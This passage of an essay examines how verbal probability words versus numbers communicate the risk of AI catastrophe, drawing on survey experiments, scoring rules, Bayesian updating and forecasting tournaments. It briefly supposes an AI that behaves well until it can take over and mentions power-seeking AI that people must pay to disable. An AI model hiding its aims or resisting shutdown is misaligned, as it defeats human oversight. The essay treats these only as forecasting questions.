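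If a report always gives the numerical range, the word may be unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 Canadians and Americans a fictional intelligence report about 1,000 civilians in danger. Some read that an outcome was "likely", some that it was "likely" with a 60–90% chance, and some only that the chance was 60–90%. Both groups who saw numbers came closer to the intended meaning than those who saw only the word, and adding the word to the numbers did not help further.

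Putting a word next to a number may even do harm. Mandel and Irwin cite an experiment in which people learned about the risks of a cancer treatment. Some saw only frequencies, such as "up to 1 in 10", and others saw the same frequencies next to words such as "common". Both groups overestimated the risks, but the group that saw the words did so far more. If a word can distort how readers understand the number beside it, then "very unlikely (10%)" is a worse way to warn about AI than "10%" alone.

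Fixed vocabularies also contradict each other. An American analyst has to call a 15% risk "very unlikely" and a British one "highly unlikely", but on the IPCC's and NATO's lists it is just "unlikely". Writers don't reliably follow their own organisation's list either. Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts use a wide range of phrases, leave out some of the official ones and may use others in unofficial ways.

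### Base rates, severity and direction

Listeners interpret a vague probability word to fit what they already believe. Heuer imagines a report that there is "little chance" of a terrorist attack on the American embassy in Cairo. An ambassador who already thought the chance was one in a hundred and one who thought it was one in four will both take the report as confirmation and learn nothing from it, though the first will do very little in response and the second will do a lot.

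People interpret a probability word partly by the base rate, meaning how often they believe such events happen. A "slight chance" of rain in Scotland suggests a higher figure than a "slight chance" of an earthquake there. Professional training does not remove this effect. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters, who learn to associate particular phrases with particular numbers, but whose interpretations vary as much as other people's when the context changes.

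How people interpret probability words also varies with their opinions about the subject. In Budescu's studies, people's interpretations of the climate panel's words correlated with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Wintle and colleagues found no correlation between politics and best estimates for their intelligence sentences, but they asked only how liberal or conservative people were, which may have had little to do with the events in the reports. Opinions about AI extinction are at least as divided as opinions about the climate. Someone who finds the idea absurd can read "a meaningful risk" as one in a million and agree with it, without finding out that the speaker meant 4%.

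The severity of an event also changes what the words mean to people. The same phrase can suggest one probability when it describes catching a disease and another when it describes dying from it. Human extinction has never happened and is about as severe as an event can be. A listener might choose a lower number because extinction has no precedent, or a higher one because they assume nobody would mention it if the risk were negligible. None of these experiments used a sentence about extinction, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

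Probability phrases can also emphasise either that something might happen or that it might not. "There is some possibility that the treatment will help" emphasises that it might, and "it is quite uncertain that the treatment will help" emphasises that it might not. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment when they read the first kind of phrase, although a separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. This is probably because people think of reasons for whichever outcome the phrase emphasises.

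This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to warn about AI using an official vocabulary. Every term that Directive 203 offers for a probability below 45% leads readers to think of reasons the event won't happen. Its terms for a 10% chance of extinction have this effect, and they also sound too mild. "A real possibility" would lead readers to think of reasons extinction might happen, but it has no definition and would probably suggest a number well above 10%.

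*Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013) describes how people choose which outcome in a range fits a word, instead of translating the word into a percentage. They tend to use "possible" for the highest outcome, even though it is unlikely, and "certain" for the lowest. If a battery usually lasts between two and five years, people say that two years is certain and five is possible. Someone who says that AI could possibly kill everyone may likewise be saying how bad the worst outcome is, and only incidentally that it has some chance of happening, so they may not have been trying to express a percentage.

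### Why speakers keep using words

Most speakers prefer to express probabilities in words. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of the US National Weather Service in which 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts on Twitter were in words, even though the service has numerical forecasts available. Accountants also prefer words, although they work with figures all day. Several experiments have found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers.

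Some reasons for using words instead of numbers serve the speaker more than the listener. Words take less effort and are harder to prove wrong later. Other reasons are more respectable, such as the worry that listeners can't handle numbers or that a number will make a rough judgement look like a measurement. A phrase's positive or negative direction is also useful information. A patient who hears "there is some hope" instead of "a 10% chance of recovery" learns what the doctor is paying attention to and perhaps what she recommends.

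The defenders of words are right that a bare percentage omits the speaker's recommendation and reasons, but the speaker can add them. Someone can say "about 10%, which I think is far too high, because nobody knows how to control such systems". The listener can then judge the probability, the recommendation and the reason separately, which is hard to do with "a serious possibility". That is a particular disadvantage for intelligence agencies, which are supposed to inform policy without recommending it.

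Reluctance to use numbers can also fade. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit tried putting scores out of ten next to probability words, so a report might call an offensive war "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, the staff resisted at first, especially to percentages, but got used to the scores. The man who ran the trial thought the scores made people pay more attention to the judgements, though he was reporting on his own project.

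People also reason better with numbers. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* describes four experiments in which participants, some of them intelligence analysts, averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. They were more accurate and more consistent with single numbers than with words. Carlsmith multiplies probabilities in this way to reach his estimate, so a reader who learned only that his premises were "likely", "very likely" and "somewhat unlikely" could not work out that their product was about 5%.

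### How language models read the words

People increasingly get reports and forecasts through language models, so how a model interprets a phrase can matter too. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven words and phrases, ten times each. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

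The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did, and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most of the other phrases, they gave higher numbers than people did. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. The models also treated opposites more symmetrically. Perfectly symmetric numbers would add up to 100%, such as 80% for "likely" and 20% for "unlikely". The numbers for those two words add up to 85% for people and about 96% for the models.

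Petridis and colleagues conclude that people will underestimate the danger when a model calls something "unlikely", because the model uses the word for a higher probability than they take it to mean. This assumes that a model uses words the same way it interprets them. The researchers tested this by giving each model a number, asking for a phrase to describe it, and then asking separately what number the phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four of the smaller models missed by more than 26 points, worse than if they had answered 50 every time. The conclusion is therefore reasonable for the stronger models, but the gap between models and people is usually only a few points, much smaller than the differences between one person and another.

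The comparison also has limits. The human averages are decades old, and the models were given each phrase outside a sentence. One model, when asked to explain its answer, gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it was estimating how often such a prompt would occur in ordinary text. Earlier research that Petridis and colleagues cite found that models give a phrase a higher number when they treat the statement it describes as true, and that this bias is much larger in models than in people. A model's summary of a report on AI risk might therefore reflect the model's own estimate of the risk as well as the author's.

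Older models had similar difficulties. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-4 differed significantly from people on 12 of 17 phrases. GPT-4 agreed with people most on "about even" and on phrases of near certainty, which are also the phrases on which people most agree with each other.

### What listeners may hear about AI

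The best-known warnings of September 2026 used words that were either undefined or defined only in a footnote. Coxon wrote that AI "could kill us all", and quiz participants typically took "could happen" to mean 40%. Hubinger endorsed the warning but gave a figure of more than 10%. Most readers probably didn't take Coxon to mean 40%, since they would have adjusted for how strange the event is, but we can't tell how far each of them adjusted. Hinton's "serious risk" has no official range either. Christiano gave figures for "meaningful risk" in a footnote, but the experiments with linked tables suggest that many readers never look there.

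The choice of phrase could change the probability people hear by a factor of ten or more. Suppose three people each believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. The first follows the British yardstick and says it is "highly unlikely". Half of the quiz participants would take that to mean 5% or less, and at least a tenth would take it to mean 1% or less. The second calls it "a realistic possibility", which fits ordinary speech but not the official definition, and half would take that to mean 60% or more. The third says "10%", so listeners will know which number is meant, though they may still wonder where it came from or trust it too much.

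The evidence is thinnest for very small risks. TidyTuesday's *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), which documents Kucharski's data, lists the answers as whole numbers, so a participant who thought "almost no chance" meant one in a thousand had to answer 0 or 1%. More than half of the answers were multiples of ten. The CIA survey offered nothing between 0 and 10%, and the Canadian analysts in Ho and colleagues' study rated phrases in the same ten-point steps. Ho and colleagues also left out "exceptionally unlikely", the climate panel's only term for risks below 1%, because it seldom appears in the panel's reports. NATO's lowest category covers everything under 10%.

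This gap hardly matters for most purposes, but it matters here because much of the disagreement about AI is over small probabilities. A superforecaster who means 0.01% and one who means 0.9% could both say there is "almost no chance" of extinction by AI, and none of these experiments shows that listeners could tell the two forecasts apart from those words.

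## Do numbers mislead the people who hear them?

Gold, Narayanan and Kapoor fear that listeners will give a guess more authority than it deserves when it is stated as a percentage. A percentage can mislead in this way even if it is clearer than a word. If it does, we would expect people to be more willing to act on a guess given as a percentage than on one given in words, for instance, and less inclined to ask for more evidence.

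### Percentages and military decisions

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials attending advanced military courses and another 3,017 people who took part online. Most of the officials were American officers at about the rank of colonel, and the rest were foreign officers and civilians from agencies such as the State Department.

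Participants read about proposed military operations, such as a raid to free hostages. Some, chosen at random, saw the analysts' estimates in words, and the others saw percentages. In one version of the raid, analysts thought it "likely" (65%) that the hostages were in a certain compound, and "very likely" (80%) that special forces could bring them out alive if they were there. They also thought it "unlikely" (35%) that the raid would wound or kill civilians. Participants then rated their support for the operation and for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

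| Participants | Operations | Change in support for acting when percentages replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials, National War College | Hostage raid, drone strike, military aid | −0.10 |
| 199 officials, Air University | Hostage raid | −0.81 |
| 1,458 people online | Hostage raid, drone strike, military aid | −0.45 |

The War College difference is small enough to be chance, but the other two differences are not. Percentages also made people more willing to wait. Among the Air University officials, average support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Both results are the opposite of what the critics fear. People who saw percentages were slightly more confident in their decisions, but that difference was not statistically significant.

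One weakness of the experiment as a test of this worry is that the percentages may have described a worse raid than the words did. An older review of how people interpret such phrases, which Friedman and colleagues use elsewhere in their analysis, gives averages of 69% for "likely", 85% for "very likely" and 16% for "unlikely". On those readings, the raid has a 59% chance of saving the hostages and a 16% chance of harming civilians, compared with 52% and 35% in the version with percentages. Some of the extra caution may therefore have been a sensible response to worse odds, and that caution could have hidden a small increase in misplaced trust. The researchers showed participants the seven possible terms in order, which may have narrowed the gap between the words and the percentages.

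The second weakness is that everyone who read about the raid also read that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. Hubinger's "I personally think" hints at such a caveat, but a "10%" headline omits it.

Jenkins, Harris and Lark provide more direct evidence in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*. They asked people to rate how knowledgeable and trustworthy an expert seemed after giving a forecast about a natural disaster. Before people learned what happened, their ratings did not consistently depend on whether the expert had said "unlikely" or "20% likelihood". Other studies they cite did find an effect. People tend to prefer advisers who give precise estimates, and in one experiment they trusted a doctor more when the doctor described a risk in numbers. But precision can make an expert less believable when it seems unwarranted, and many people reacted to Hubinger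 this way.

### Percentages and the people who give them

Numbers had a clearer bad effect on the accuracy of the people giving them. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the War College officials and 1,561 people online to judge 35 statements about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven probability terms. The researchers converted all the answers to a common scale and calculated Brier scores. Participants who used percentages scored worse than those who used words, by 14% among the officials and 11% among the online group.

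The main reason was overconfidence. The officials' answers were on average 26 points away from 50% when they used percentages, and 19 points when they used words. Someone who is nearly sure may write 95% but choose "very likely" from a list, which the scoring treats as a lower figure. The researchers mention that people may have avoided the extreme terms because they took them to mean something more extreme than intended. When the researchers scored the words by their ordinary meanings, the gap among officials fell to 6%.

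Most of the damage from using numbers came from the worst forecasters. Among people who scored better than the median, those who used numbers did about as well as those who used words. Training may also help. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

This is a reason to distrust extreme estimates of AI catastrophe, such as zero or 99%, from people without forecasting practice. It is a weaker reason for them to use words instead, because an overconfident person who says "almost no chance" is still overconfident, and the vaguer phrase makes the mistake harder to see.

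### Ranges and stated confidence

A speaker could try to keep a number from carrying false authority by giving a range. In their third experiment, Jenkins and colleagues told 246 people that a flood or forest fire had a "20%", "15–25%" or "10–30%" likelihood of spreading a certain distance. People found the event about equally likely and equally worrying in all three cases. The researchers suggest that people may reduce a range to a single point because they can't take an imprecise action. So a modest range probably does little to change how people use a forecast. A range such as 1–40% might do more, but the experiment didn't test one that wide.

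People may also find ranges less useful when a risk is small. In one experiment in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010), participants thought a range was more useful for decisions when the probability was high, and a single figure more useful when it was low.

It seems to work better to tell people how well founded the number is. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) splits "confidence" into three questions: how much reliable evidence there is, how much analysts disagree, and how far further study could change the estimate. The researchers gave 223 officials at the National War College stories about a hostage raid, a drone strike and a possible terrorist plot against air travel. Each story included a probability and a short answer to each question, and the researchers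 varied all four at random.

Officials responded to every one of them. The answer about further study had its largest effect on whether they favored waiting, as it should. When the analysts largely agreed and did not expect their estimate to change, support for gathering more information averaged 4.31 out of 7. It averaged at least 5 when the analysts disagreed, expected that the estimate could change, or both. Every official saw some statement of confidence, so the experiment can't show how people misread a bare percentage. It does show that officials use the extra information when they get it, although the researchers warn against treating the size of the effects as realistic.

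Ordinary people can also supply this information. In a second experiment, 1,000 people online made political forecasts and rated their answers on the same three questions. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences made sense. When forecasting whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, for instance, they tended to say they had plenty of evidence and were unlikely to change their minds, but that reasonable people could disagree.

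Officials may not realise how much they use probabilities. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) reports that participants in these experiments often insisted that fine differences in probability would not affect their decisions, but their answers showed that these differences did.

### Who gets blamed for a wrong forecast?

Experts also have a selfish reason to avoid numbers. Tetlock complained that "could" is easier to explain away afterwards than 20%. In a review of *War and Chance*, Heard (2019), a CIA officer writing under a pen name, says analysts "might never say" aloud that they fear numbers make advisers easier to blame.

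When an unlikely event happens, a forecaster who gave a number loses less credibility than one who only called it "unlikely". In the first experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast that used words, a number or both to say how likely lava was to travel a certain distance. The lava then went that far. The volcanologist lost credibility whatever the wording, but lost the least after saying "20% likelihood" and the most after saying "unlikely". The loss was significantly greater with "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than with the number alone. In a second experiment, "10–30%" protected the expert about as well as "20%". Dieckmann and colleagues found that sources who gave ranges were blamed less and seen as more credible than those who gave single figures.

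The advantage of using a number reverses when the forecast turns out right. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) asked 258 people, and then 601 in a second study, to imagine following a financial adviser's forecast about a share price. When the adviser gave a low probability of a large rise, people thought better of one who had used a number if the price rose anyway, but better of one who had said "unlikely" if it fell. For high probabilities, the format made no difference.

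Collins and Mandel attribute this to the advice that people infer from the words. "Unlikely to rise" sounds like advice not to buy, so the adviser gets credit if the advice was good and blame if it was bad. "A 20% chance of a rise" is more ambiguous as advice. Once they controlled for how clear the implied advice was and whether it worked out, the accuracy of the probability had almost no effect on credibility.

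This gives people who warn about AI a poor incentive. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to credit a forecaster who said 10%. If people survive, the share-price experiments suggest they will judge someone who said "unlikely" more favourably. Critics can also mock a warner who gives a date once that date passes. Someone who speaks of a "serious risk" with no date avoids this, though none of these experiments tested such a phrase. Jenkins and colleagues expect that when an event does happen, people would judge a forecaster who said "a chance", which draws attention to the event happening, about as favourably as one who gave a number.

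Friedman thinks that few analysts are vague for selfish reasons, and that vagueness is most common at the top of government and among pundits. He also argues that it can backfire, because critics can choose the least flattering interpretation. Heard finds the argument rigorous but thinks it underplays politics. For example, leaders remember their own decisions favorably, so a president's later complaint about vague advice is weak evidence that a number would have changed his mind.

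### What gets lost in retelling

Numbers can also mislead when people repeat them without the event or date they refer to. Shendruk changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030" while attacking the number, so the mistake can't have come from trusting it too much.

A table in the same commentary lists five well-known people's p(doom) figures without giving a time frame for any of them. The figures range from "above 0%" for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, through 10–30% for Elon Musk, to above 95% for Yudkowsky. A reader would naturally assume all five were answering the same question and conclude that Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is at least three times as likely as Musk does. But if one of them meant this decade and the other meant this century, they might disagree much less than that.

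Election forecasts suggest that people can hear a probability correctly and still misunderstand what it refers to. A candidate expected to get 52% of the vote may have an 80% chance of winning, and someone who mistakes the 80% for a vote share will expect a landslide. *Projecting Confidence* (2021) reports a survey experiment in which forecasts of the chance of winning confused some potential voters. Compared with estimates of vote share, these forecasts also changed how close people thought the race was and whether they thought their own vote mattered.

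### From hostage raids to extinction

The evidence from military decisions applies only loosely to AI. Most of the probabilities in the raid case were between 35% and 80%, while many estimates of AI catastrophe are 10% or lower. The officials also knew what a raid involves and could picture it failing.

A bigger difference is that the raid was itself the risky action, so a cautious official would oppose it or wait. With AI, a cautious official might restrict development to avoid a catastrophe, or put off restrictions until there is better evidence. We can't infer from the finding that numbers make people more cautious whether a stated 10% would encourage restrictions or delay them.

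Experiments on other warnings don't settle the question either. In one that Jenkins and colleagues cite, more people recommended an evacuation when they read the chance of a volcanic eruption as a numerical range rather than in words, apparently because numbers seemed more certain. This gives the critics' worry some support. In another they cite, people were more willing to take a medicine when they read the chance of side effects, at most 14%, as a number, apparently because words made the risk seem larger. "10%" could therefore alarm people less than "a serious risk", even though a 10% chance of everyone dying is very high.

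Speakers can still guard against the mistakes that people have made with AI figures. They should state the event and the date in the same sentence as the number. A calendar year is safer than "within the next decade", which is easily confused with "by the end of the decade". Next, they should give the main reason for the figure. Collins and Mandel recommend using numbers for forecasts and reasoned arguments for advice, so that listeners don't have to guess the advice from the wording. Speakers should then say what would change the figure, since the War College officials used that information when deciding whether to wait.

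The deadline and reasons that accompany a probability have to be stated briefly. *Communicating Uncertainty* warns that expert knowledge can do harm if it creates unwarranted confidence or is stated so hesitantly that "overstated claims push it aside". Someone might say, "I think there is about a 10% chance that AI kills all humans by the end of 2036, mainly because we can't check what a system smarter than us is trying to do. A reliable way to check would bring me down to 2%." A headline may still include only the 10%, but anyone who looks up the quotation will find the deadline and a reason they can dispute.

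## Can probabilities of catastrophe be scored and updated?

Weather forecasters find out within a day whether it rained, so they can compare their probabilities with hundreds of past results. Someone who gives a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2036 has no such results to learn from. She can still update her probability as evidence arrives, but other people can score her forecasts only if they survive to see the outcomes.

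### Why honesty gets the best score

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the meteorologist Glenn Brier complained that forecasters often found it easier to analyse the existing scoring systems than the weather, and might then forecast something they didn't expect. He wanted a score that would not tempt them to do this.

Under the Brier score, this doesn't pay. Suppose a forecaster's true credence is *p* and she states *q*. If the event happens, her score is (1 − *q*)², and if it doesn't, her score is *q*². She thinks the first outcome has probability *p*, so she expects a score of

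*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

Lower scores are better. The probability she states, *q*, doesn't affect the first part, *p*(1 − *p*), and the second part is zero only when *q* equals *p*, the probability she believes. If she believes 10%, she expects a score of 0.09 for stating 10%, 0.10 for stating zero and 0.25 for stating 50%.

Other rules that look fair fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the unsquared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Someone who believes a disaster is 10% likely would then expect a penalty of 0.18 for saying 10% but only 0.10 for saying zero. Anyone who thought a disaster less than 50% likely would get the lowest expected penalty by saying zero.

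A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by stating her true credence. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back to at least 1952. They also warn that two forecasters' scores are directly comparable only if both answered the same questions, because some things are easier to predict than others. Honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if the forecaster wants the best average score. If only first place wins a prize, she may do better by reporting more extreme probabilities than she believes.

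An honest forecaster can still be badly wrong, and she finds out only by comparing many forecasts with results. Brier checked one series of 85 rain forecasts and found that it rained only half the time when the forecasters had given at least an 80% chance.

The other common proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Metaculus uses versions of it, according to the Alignment Forum's *Scoring Rules*. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who said 10% gets a penalty of 2.3, one who said 1% gets 4.6, and one who said 0.1% gets 6.9. Their Brier scores would be 0.81, 0.98 and 0.998, so the last two forecasters would score almost the same.

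The logarithmic score also penalises understating a danger more than overstating it. Someone who says 0.1% when the right answer is 10% will score 0.37 worse on average than an accurate forecaster, while the reverse mistake will score only 0.10 worse. On the Brier score, both mistakes cost about 0.01. The logarithmic score is therefore the better choice for small risks of very large harms, despite its infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens.

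### One outcome, and nobody to score it

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction by the end of 2036 and another gives 1%. If humanity survives, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0001. The second forecaster scored better, but both thought survival was likely, so it is only weak evidence for the second forecast. If you knew that one of the two figures was right and initially thought each equally likely, you should now think there is a 52% chance that the second is right.

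If humanity does not survive, the forecaster who gave the higher probability of catastrophe did much better, but nobody will be alive to see the score. This also removes the incentive to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p*, states *q*, and cares only about scores that someone will live to read. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, she ignores the (1 − *q*)² penalty for a catastrophe. Her expected score is then (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* is zero, whatever she believes. The logarithmic score has the same flaw. Many people would give an honest answer anyway, even without an incentive from the scoring rule.

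Survivors could score forecasts of a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity, and perhaps forecasts of losing control of AI. That would restore the incentive to forecast accurately, but each forecast would still cover only one question. It takes on the order of 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, and the Good Judgment Project needed nine months to collect enough answers.

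### How far should evidence move a credence?

People can improve a credence without a score by updating it when they learn something. Under Bayes' rule, they multiply their odds of catastrophe by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if a catastrophe were coming than if it weren't.

Suppose researchers discover that an important safety technique stops working on larger models, and everyone agrees that this discovery is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Someone who had put the probability of catastrophe at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become 3 to 9, or 25%. Someone who had put it at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which become 3 to 99, or about 2.9%. The table repeats the calculation for further discoveries of the same strength.

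| Discoveries so far | Started at 10% | Started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 2.9% |
| Two | 50% | 8.3% |
| Three | 75% | 21% |
| Four | 90% | 45% |
| Five | 96% | 71% |

Both people reacted correctly to the first discovery, yet the gap between them grew from 9 percentage points to 22. The worried person's odds are still 11 times the sceptic's, and remain so after every discovery, because the same evidence multiplies both by the same amount. Their starting points matter less as evidence accumulates, and after five discoveries both think a catastrophe is more likely than not. But the discoveries have to be independent of one another, so five reports of the same experiment count as one discovery.

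People can share all their evidence, reason well and still disagree. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did little to change each other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They may not have been listening, or they may have started far apart and heard nothing strong enough to bring them together.

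Numbers can help people tell these cases apart. If the sceptic moves from 1% to 2.9% after the discovery, she agrees with the worried person about what it means, and they should discuss why they started so far apart. If she moves only to 1.5%, her likelihood ratio was about 1.5, so they should discuss the discovery itself. If each had just said that they were "somewhat more concerned", neither would know which of these to discuss.

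Bayes' rule also helps people catch the mistake of raising their p(doom) after bad news without lowering it after good news. Suppose the technique would fail with 60% probability if a catastrophe is coming and 20% if it isn't. Someone whose p(doom) is 10% should then expect it to fail with 24% probability. If it fails, her p(doom) should rise to 25%, and if it keeps working, it should drop to about 5.3%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, equals her original 10%. So if a failure would raise her estimate, a success has to lower it.

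The 60% and the 20% that go into the rule are guesses, and two people who guess differently will reach different conclusions. But they now have a narrower question to argue about, and safety researchers know more about why a technique might fail than about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

### What the 2022 tournament's first answers showed

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, concede that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback is slow and good proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find. The obvious proxies are questions about the next few years. If the people who predict those best also agree about the distant risks, we might trust their estimates of those risks.

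The 2022 tournament was a chance to try this. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had been answered, including some about AI. The probabilities below come from *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. The first three rows show the probabilities forecasters gave to the scores that AI models went on to achieve on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY).

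| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. If we treat each group as a single forecaster, each result was two to four times more likely on the experts' view than on the superforecasters'. The four results aren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this affected all four. If they were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but as evidence they are probably worth a little more than a single result.

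Across all subjects, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, where the experts did worse. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. As individuals, though, they failed to beat a simple formula based on nothing changing, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

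The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of the risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, so neither the sceptics nor the people who are worried can claim to be the better forecasters. This isn't strong evidence that skill is irrelevant, because thirty-eight questions are well short of the hundred or so needed to identify skill, and most of them had little to do with how an AI catastrophe might happen.

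Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but their answers to Carlsmith's six premises suggest that they did not necessarily underestimate the danger. They already gave an 80% chance that people could build the systems he describes by 2070, and raising it to 100% would lift the product of their six answers only from 0.21% to 0.26%. Their low estimate comes mainly from the later premises, about what happens after an AI disaster, and an AI winning a maths medal is very weak evidence about those. Faster progress could still affect the later premises by giving people less time to prepare, but that would need a separate argument.

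### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

A larger set of forecasts also tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

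Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he joined a panel that regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. Most predictions were lower, but models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July.

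The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027.

The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent, erred in the other direction but came closer than most. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculate that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. Todd puts it at 70–90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade the scenario this closely because they had given specific figures, which a forecast like "AI will advance very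 fast" lacks.

These results are useful, but Todd counted which forecasts were too slow or too fast instead of giving each forecaster a Brier score. Many of the misses also share a cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and forecasters who assumed a rate between the faster and slower trends were then wrong about nearly everything at once. If progress had slowed, the same people's forecasts might have looked too fast on a dozen questions.

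Most forecasters, like Todd, were also right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now. So they underestimated AI's capabilities but not its economic effects. A catastrophe would be an effect on the world too, but these 18 months don't show whether forecasters would underestimate its likelihood, as they did AI's capabilities, or get it about right. The 18 months are still a good reason to distrust anyone whose low estimate of the risk depends on powerful AI being decades away.

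### Smaller harms and conditional trees

Questions about test scores and revenue may be less useful than questions whose answers would change people's minds about catastrophe. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find such questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the researchers defined as AI reducing the world's population to below 5,000. The interviewees then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would considerably change that probability, sometimes assuming that an earlier event had already happened. A series of such events forms a tree, with a new probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

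The researchers turned the events into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how each answer would change their estimate of extinction risk. From this they calculated each question's value of information, meaning how much a person expects to learn from the answer. A question about a shocking event has little value by this measure if the event almost certainly won't happen. In the example of the safety technique that might fail, someone who gives the catastrophe a 10% probability expects a Brier score of 0.09. Learning whether the technique failed would lower her expected score to 0.083 on average, a reduction of about 8%.

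The most informative question for the superforecasters was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response. It scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value. The next, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take away some people's rights or resources by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Another was whether developers would have to spend more than $5 million to disable an AI that was seeking power. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

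Smaller harms are appealing stand-ins for catastrophe because people will be around to score the forecasts, and superforecasters took them seriously. The experts were more interested than the superforecasters in whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI. These rankings are tentative because only eight superforecasters took part, and they made quick judgements about remote events. Even the best question would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

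A smaller harm can also change both sides' forecasts without showing whose were more accurate. Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agreed on the chance that power-seeking AI would do a trillion dollars of damage, so if it did, that would not be much evidence for either side over the other. But by their own figures, Carlsmith would then put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 38% and the superforecasters at 2%. Testing them against each other would require a question on which they expect different answers, such as how well companies and governments recover after losing control of a less capable system.

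The absence of smaller harms is just as hard to interpret. Ten quiet years should greatly lower the estimate of someone who expects a series of worsening accidents before a catastrophe, but will hardly lower the estimate of someone who expects an AI to behave well until it can take over. Forecasters should say in advance which they expect, because afterwards it will be too easy to claim they had predicted a quiet decade. Conditional Trees describes plans for a version of this check, which will test whether forecasters update as they said they would once its questions begin to resolve in 2030.

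### Predicting other forecasters

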